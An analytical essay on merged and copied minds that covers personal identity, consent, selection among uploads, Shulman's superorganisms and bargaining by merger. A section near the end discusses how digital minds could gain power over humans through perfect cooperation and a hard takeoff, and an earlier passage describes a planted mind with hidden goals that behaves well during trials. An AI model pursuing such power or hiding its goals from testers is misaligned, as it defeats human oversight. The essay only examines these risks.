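Other philosophers think experience can't be vague, so there either is or isn't something it is like to be a particular robot. Christof Koch takes a view of this sort when he predicts that two linked minds would abruptly give way to one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson object that the number of minds could then drop suddenly from 201 to one while the robots kept behaving and answering questions almost exactly as before.

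They also imagine 200 robots that share a processor, which produces 999,999 of each robot's experiences. Each robot also has one faint experience of its own, such as a barely noticeable circle at the edge of its vision. A switch turns off these private experiences. If only one mind is then left, flipping the switch repeatedly would turn 200 minds into one and back again, with almost no change in what anyone experiences. If 200 minds are left, they all have exactly the same experiences from the same processor, and it is hard to see what makes them 200 minds rather than one.

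The argument is strong for anyone who thinks that the connections between mental processes settle where one mind ends and another begins. Koch would accept the leap. This kind of vagueness is also harder to believe in than Parfit's, because his doubtful cases are about whether a later person is the same as an earlier one, while the doubt about a half-merged mind is over how many people are feeling something now. Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest that the Hogan twins may be a real example.

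### One headache or two?

The number of minds also affects how much happiness or suffering there is. In *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, Jeff Sebo presented joint work on this with the philosopher Luke Roelofs. Sebo thinks that if two minds have access to a single pleasure, both benefit, but it should probably count only once toward the total. Any further pleasure each mind takes in having it would count separately, so linking minds could still increase the total. Linking them could also lower the total if the connections used capacity that could have produced pleasure directly.

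Sebo found this question hard and offered this answer as his current view. One advantage is that nobody could multiply happiness just by linking a million minds to one pleasant afternoon. Another is that we could sometimes work out total happiness without knowing how many minds there are.

The rule is less attractive for pain. Suppose Albert has a headache and someone links Bob, who felt fine a moment ago, so that he has it too. If there is still only one pain to count, linking Bob adds only his dismay to the total. But Bob can fairly complain about the headache itself, which suggests that such totals leave out something important.

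It also matters whether Bob has Albert's own headache or a copy of it, since everyone would count a copy as a second pain. Hirstein argues that people in a mindmeld would share the same experience, because he wants to refute the claim that conscious states are necessarily private. Sotala found that part of the book "somewhat uninteresting", but it affects how many pains we should count.

### Death, consent and old contracts

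Sotala and Valpola ask whether two minds that coalesce fully have died, and whether forcing someone to coalesce amounts to murder. They leave both questions open. Zohny and Savulescu, who are mainly concerned with how doctors should treat people who link their brains by choice, write that a rapid merger could disrupt so many of a person's direct psychological connections that it would be "a kind of death". A gradual merger might preserve these connections, so that both people persist.

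The four mergers show a problem with this answer. Going slowly turns one large loss into several small ones, but Albert can still end up with 41 per cent. If direct connections matter most, as Parfit thought, a slow merger is no better for Albert than a fast one that ends in the same mind. Yet a ten-year-old goes through something similar in growing up, and few people call that death. The clearest advantage of a slow merger is practical, since Albert has time to notice what is happening and stop.

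Zohny and Savulescu suggest that if people can freely choose euthanasia, they might also be able to choose a rapid merger. It seems to follow that forcing one on somebody would be close to killing. A forced gradual merger might leave the victim alive, but it would take away his privacy and his control over his own thoughts. Legislators could therefore ban forced merging without deciding whether Albob is Albert. Albert could also survive a merger and be harmed, because Zohny and Savulescu warn that one mind might dominate and leave the other "locked out".

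Even volunteers may struggle to give proper consent. Merging can change what a person values, and some philosophers argue that nobody can know enough in advance to choose such a change rationally. Zohny and Savulescu consider advance directives, in which people state what should happen if they later lose the capacity to decide. Albert's directive could require doctors to end the merger if it altered his core values.

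But Albob might like his new values and refuse. Zohny and Savulescu compare him to a patient with Parkinson's disease who accepts deep brain stimulation on condition that it preserves her personality. The stimulation makes her more impulsive and changes her interests, and she is so content that she turns down an adjustment that might reverse the changes. They conclude that directives are not well suited to these cases. With a fixed end date, no one would have to ask Albob, but he might regard the separation as his own death.

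If one person in a partial merger wants to stay linked and the other wants to leave, Zohny and Savulescu see no reason why anyone should have to keep sharing experiences. They find it harder to say what should happen if a fully merged pair turns back into two people for a few hours each week. If the merged mind wanted antidepressants that the two original people refused, a doctor would have to weigh the wishes of three patients.

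Contracts raise similar problems. Sotala and Valpola ask whether Albob must keep agreements that Albert or Bob made, and what happens if he signs a contract and then splits. They note that the law is already unclear when one personality of a person with dissociative identity disorder makes an agreement and the others do not.

Debts seem manageable. Albob should presumably take on what both men owed, as companies generally do when they merge, because otherwise people could merge to escape their creditors. Sebo gives the example of a president who should apologize for what a predecessor did, even though everyone knows the predecessor was to blame. Albob could likewise inherit obligations he never chose. Personal promises are harder. If Albert had agreed to work only for one university and Bob only for its rival, Albob could not keep both agreements. And if Albob married and later split back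 into two men, both would remember making the vow.

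## Would merged minds displace separate ones, and would that be good?

Many people would refuse to become half of someone like Albob. Sotala and Valpola suspected that their refusal might not matter in the long run, because minds willing to merge could come to outnumber the rest.

### How selection would work

Sotala and Valpola argue that traits which help an upload earn money would spread, because uploads reproduce differently from people. In rich countries, the number of children people have depends more on how many they want than on how talented they are. A top-earning lawyer may have none while someone on the minimum wage has three, and children often don't share their parents' preferences. An upload's copies start with all of its skills and preferences, and it can make as many as it can pay for. An employer might even pay for the right to copy it.

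If the best upload in a profession is 0.1 per cent more effective than the second best, and doesn't mind being copied, every employer might choose copies of it. It could then have millions of copies while its nearest rival has none. Sotala and Valpola apply the same reasoning to merging. If merged minds do better work, uploads who don't care about preserving their personal identity will gain an edge by merging, and their indifference will spread until a large part of humanity shares it.

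The claim about the 0.1 per cent depends on fierce competition. Normally the second-best worker could make up the difference by accepting slightly lower pay. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a market in which this would fail. Uploads keep copying themselves as long as a copy can earn its hardware rent, so wages fall until they barely cover that rent. Suppose the best lawyer earns 100 dollars a day and pays 100 dollars a day in rent. The second best does 99.90 dollars' worth of work a day and pays the same rent, so he loses ten cents a day and eventually has to shut down.

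Even then, employers would have to be able to measure such a small difference, and the same upload would have to be best at every version of the job. Hanson, whose essay introduced the argument about copying, also thought that a large family of copies might do badly at creative work because its members would think too much alike.

It is also unclear whether merging would give uploads a competitive advantage. Two merged uploads still need roughly the hardware of two, unless engineers can eliminate the duplication between their brains. If only one stream of thought remains, the merged mind can do only one job at a time, and it would need to be about twice as good at that job as either upload was alone to earn the required 200 dollars a day. A merged mind that kept two streams could hold two jobs, so even a small gain from shared knowledge would make merging worthwhile. Competition would therefore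 tend to favour minds that pool their memories but keep thinking separately, much more than full mergers, which most threaten the survival of separate people.

An upload might be willing to be copied without being willing to merge. If she is deeply attached to her identity, she might still happily sell copies of herself, because the original loses nothing. Sotala and Valpola point out that she might also let a copy merge while she stayed as she was. But the copy would have the same attachments and might refuse. Competition could therefore fill the world with copies of someone who doesn't want to merge.

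### Copies that trust one another

Trust is one of the main reasons to merge, but Shulman describes a way for uploads to trust each other while staying separate. They would form what he calls a superorganism, in which copied uploads act for the group and accept the deletion of individual copies.

The method starts with a saved upload. Its owners copy it and test the copies exhaustively, by watching how they behave in staged situations and by inspecting their software. Every fresh copy has the same motives, so the results apply to all of them. Experience might change a copy's values, so each one agrees to be deleted after a short period of work and replaced by a fresh copy. The group can also save an upload when it is rested and keen, and use that version for every short task. Millions of such copies could cooperate without contracts or courts.

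In this case, acceptance of deletion spreads. Shulman thinks some people already have this attitude. A soldier who would die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life's projects. Others might see deletion as no worse than forgetting a night of drinking.

Hanson doubted that uploads would need even this much unity. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argued that property rights, contracts and trade would bring most of the same gains. An upload could agree before being copied that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for itself. He also saw a drawback in restarting everyone from one saved version, because copies that adapt to different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to combine what they have learned in a single mind.

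Merging has its best chance of a competitive advantage in solving that last problem. If Sotala and Valpola are right that minds can pool their memories, a company could send a hundred copies to learn a hundred trades and then combine the results. Shulman's superorganism would have to choose one of the hundred and delete the others. Copies would also be easier to join, as Sotala noted in 2009. The selection argument is therefore stronger for families of copies than for strangers like the economist and the physicist, although strangers have more to teach each other.

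### An alliance that nobody can break

Minds with different goals might also merge as a bargain, each adopting the other's goal in return for having its own adopted. Sotala and Valpola imagine one mind that wants to protect Finland's economic interests and another that wants to protect Sweden's. The countries are neighbours with similar cultures, so one mind could serve both fairly easily. In an ordinary alliance either side might cheat, but the merged minds would no longer be separate parties. A merger with a mind devoted to Uganda's interests would take more thought, because serving both countries at once might be harder.

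To see what they could gain, suppose each mind has 10 units of resources. It can keep each unit for its own country, where it is worth 1, or put it into a joint project, where it is worth 0.7 to every country.

| What the minds do | Value to Finland | Value to Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep everything | 10 | 10 |
| Both contribute everything | 14 | 14 |
| Only the Swedish mind contributes | 17 | 7 |
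| Only the Finnish mind contributes | 7 | 17 |

Both countries do better if both minds contribute than if neither does. But each mind gets back only 0.7 for every unit it contributes, so it does better by keeping its units whatever the other does. Two selfish minds that can't make a binding agreement will therefore keep everything and end up with 10 each. A merged mind that cares equally about both countries counts a contributed unit as 1.4 and a kept unit as 1, so it contributes everything.

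The result depends on the weights. Suppose the merged mind gives Finland a weight of 0.8 and Sweden 0.2. A Finnish unit is then worth 0.8 if the mind keeps it for Finland and 0.7 in the joint project. A Swedish unit is worth 0.2 if kept for Sweden and 0.7 in the project. The merged mind therefore keeps the Finnish units and contributes the Swedish ones, so Finland gets 17 and Sweden gets 7, the same as if the Finnish mind had cheated. This happens whenever Finland's weight is above 0.7. Merging removes the chance to cheat later, but makes it far more important to know beforehand what the other mind really wants and how the merged mind will weigh the two goals. The merged mind must also retain both goals.

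Different beliefs cause a further problem. Andrew Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied two parties who build a machine to act for both. In his example, a robot must divide a cake between its two owners. Each owner values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will look red to the robot, and her co-owner is 90 per cent sure it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. They could instead agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and her co-owner gets it if it looks green. Each then expects 27 (90 per cent of 30), so both prefer the bet.

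A robot that always gave the two owners equal weight would not honour this bet. It would cut a red cake in half, because two halves are worth 40 in total and a whole cake only 30. Critch proved that no other fixed weights would work either. For an arrangement to be one where neither party could do better without the other doing worse, it has to shift weight over time toward whoever predicted the machine's observations more accurately. Fixed weights are enough only when the parties have the same beliefs.

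A merged mind would presumably come to have one set of beliefs, but the two original minds have to decide whether to merge while they still disagree. They might agree to a bet like Alice's, but a merged mind that cared equally about both goals would want to break it once the result was known. To prevent this, they would have to build the shifting weights into the merged mind. Critch also assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs, and he leaves open how to stop them from lying about their beliefs and wishes to get a better deal.

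### Reasons to refuse

Even honest minds can be wrong about whether they agree. Sotala and Valpola imagine two minds that merge to promote communism, study it together, and then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Alternatively, one might conclude that communism doesn't work while the other stays loyal to it.

Dishonest minds are a greater danger. An enemy might build a mind for a particular group to absorb, and give it hidden goals, false information or a defect that damages whatever it joins. Secrets are another obstacle. Someone willing to reveal their own may still not want to reveal what friends or patients have told them in confidence. Anyone who shares a state secret today has to consider whether an enemy might kidnap and torture the recipient. The risk would be greater if the enemy could reliably extract everything a captured mind knew.

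Uploads could reduce some of these risks by first merging copies of themselves, watching what happened and deleting the failures. This would catch an accidental conflict over Lenin more easily than it would catch a saboteur built to behave well during the trial. The copies would also have to accept being deleted.

Legislators might restrict merging, perhaps to stop employers from pressuring everyone to do it. Sotala and Valpola doubt that a ban would have much effect if merging were very useful and hard to police. Merging might also have military uses, such as better coordination in battle, which could start an arms race.

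Minds could avoid many of these dangers if they traded knowledge and kept their own goals. Sotala and Valpola compare this to the way bacteria pass genes to one another. A bacterium doesn't need a strict genetic identity, since new genes may help it survive and replicate, and a merged mind might likewise absorb any memories that could be useful, whoever they came from. The comparison supports trading memories much better than merging, because bacteria that swap genes remain separate cells. Bacteria are also more selective than the comparison suggests, since they have enzymes that cut up foreign DNA, much of which comes from viruses.

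A gene is also easier to separate from a bacterium than knowledge is from a person. In his review of Hirstein's book a year later, Sotala admitted that he and Valpola had said little about where in the brain preferences come from. He now thought that some come from automatic habits, some from the good or bad feelings the brain attaches to what it perceives, and some from the executive processes that Hirstein identifies with the self.

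If so, it may be very hard to copy a skill without copying some of what its owner cares about. A good trader may be good partly because risky opportunities look exciting. Someone who copied the trader's memories without the excitement might know the same facts and still miss the opportunity. Someone who copied both might start gambling. Facts such as a phone number or the boiling point of ethanol should be easier to move, but people can already look those up.

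### Merging and AI takeoff

In the companion paper on digital minds, Sotala lists merging among the ways such minds could gain power over humans. People in large groups often leave the work to others, because each person's contribution makes little difference and everyone benefits anyway. Digital minds might achieve "perfect co-operation" if they had identical goals and no self-interest. Developers could build them that way, uploads could form a superorganism, or minds with a common goal could merge. Linking minds without fully merging them might help hold a superorganism together, and linked minds could also communicate much faster.

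These advantages could contribute to a hard takeoff, in which an AI gains power so quickly that it dominates before people can react. But Sotala thought the benefits of cooperation depended on how easily people or the minds themselves could modify digital minds, and noted that uploads might cooperate no better than people do now. He also warned that a slower course could be dangerous. Several coalitions might hold one another in check for years until something, such as a merger between two of them, upset the balance.

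In 2011, while drafting the paper with Valpola, Sotala said he was surprised that joining brains might be the easiest route to a singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence transforms the world. AI has since advanced a long way without uploads or exocortices, so joining brains now looks unlikely to be the easiest route. The argument about cooperation could still apply to AI systems, since developers can copy them exactly. But identical goals don't guarantee good teamwork, as Hanson pointed out in *Shulman On Superorgs*. For example, two firefighters may both want to save a house, but each may assume that the other has turned on the water.

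### What would be left to care about

Sotala and Valpola consider an extreme case of the trade in memories, in which exchange and theft leave every large merged mind knowing almost everything the others know. The minds would then differ only in their core preferences, meaning their ultimate goals. It might no longer make much sense to talk about individuals, or even about particular merged minds. It would be more natural to ask how much wealth and power supported each goal. This could happen only if knowledge could easily be transferred without goals, and Sotala's later review gives reason to doubt that it could.

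In such a world, open-ended goals should do better than narrow ones. Sotala and Valpola think a mind that only wants to replicate would have an advantage over an otherwise equal mind that also wants to protect a particular landmark.

The size of this advantage depends on how much room there is to grow. Suppose the replicator doubles in size every month, while the other mind grows by only 99.9 per cent because it spends a little on its landmark. After a hundred months the replicator would be only about 5 per cent larger, and both would have run out of room long before then, because each would have to grow more than 10³⁰-fold. Once they were competing for a fixed supply of hardware, though, what the other mind spends on its landmark could matter as much as the second-best lawyer's ten cents a day.

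Hanson instead expected evolution to favour minds that sought the highest long-term return and gave up any "frills" that didn't contribute to it. He thought uploads who made copies just because they liked having them would be numerous at first, but would lose out to uploads who invested more carefully. This outcome is hardly more appealing, since the frills might include most of what people enjoy.

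Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The future of human evolution*, had already warned that evolution might keep producing complex and intelligent organization while gradually eliminating every form of being we care about. Shulman counts happiness, humour and conscious experience itself among the possible losses. Sotala shared the worry, and in *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) he cites Bostrom's scenario of people who hand over all their thinking to programs that are not conscious. A merged mind would presumably still feel something, so merging does not lead directly to that outcome. But a mind that had already stopped caring about its identity would have one less reason to resist further changes that made it more productive.

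Bostrom thought that under some conditions the only remedy would be a global policy to control evolution. Shulman argues that superorganisms could make such a policy possible. Two hostile states could inspect each other with joint teams of loyal copies, and return each copy to its saved state before it could pass on any secrets. He acknowledges that the same methods could maintain a totalitarian government forever.

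Merging might protect some goals too. In a bargain like the one between Finland and Sweden, a goal that takes few resources to satisfy can survive because its owner brings something valuable to the merger. Even a replicator might agree to look after a landmark if the other mind brought enough knowledge.

### The case for the hivemind

John Danaher and Steve Petersen, in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, argue that losing our individuality could be good. They cite the exocortex as one technology that might make it possible. They focus on the extreme case, in which people dissolve into a group and cannot be recovered as separate agents. They imagine a collective like the Borg in Star Trek, except that it politely offers everyone a choice.

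Sotala and Valpola begin by asking readers to keep an open mind. Most Europeans of the late 1700s had moral views that we now reject, for example about slavery, women's rights and homosexuality, so our belief in the importance of individuals might also be mistaken. But those changes mostly gave more individuals protections that only some had before, so they seem to be better evidence that earlier societies valued individuals too little than that we value them too much.

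Danaher and Petersen then give four reasons to find a hivemind attractive. It could make people more intimate, help them solve problems, make them less selfish and give their lives more meaning. They consider the objection that intimacy requires two people, and reply that lovers already try to break down the barriers between them, so complete merger only takes this further. That isn't convincing, because a lighter link would let lovers share feelings while remaining two people.

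The argument that merged minds would be better at solving problems is stronger. Modern science already depends on large teams, and a cure for cancer matters far more than who finds it. But people can share knowledge and plans without merging into one mind, so this argument too mainly supports looser links between minds.

On selfishness, Danaher and Petersen draw on Parfit's idea that people care more about others once they stop seeing themselves as deeply separate. A hivemind that included everyone would have no outsiders to neglect, but a smaller one could be as selfish as any person. The mind that served Finland and Sweden, for example, would have no reason to be fair to Uganda.

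Sotala and Valpola argue that many people find meaning by belonging to something larger than themselves, and that a hivemind might outlive its members as companies outlive their founders. This would appeal much more to someone who mainly wants their projects to continue than to someone who wants to be there to see them.

Danaher and Petersen also answer two philosophers who think individuality is harder to give up. Christine Korsgaard argues that whatever goes on in one human body has to produce a single plan of action, which makes the body the basic kind of agent. Tim Christie argues that humans are separate organisms and that our morality reflects this. Danaher and Petersen reply that both arguments depend on present technology, as Korsgaard and Christie accept. This reply works against the claim that we can't stop being individuals but doesn't show that we would be better off if we did.

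Danaher and Petersen insist that nobody should have to join. Like Zohny and Savulescu, they compare joining to voluntary euthanasia if it would end the self. They suggest trying milder forms of union before doing anything irreversible. But they assume that those who refuse can carry on as before. In the market Shulman describes, an upload that refused to merge might soon be unable to pay for its hardware.
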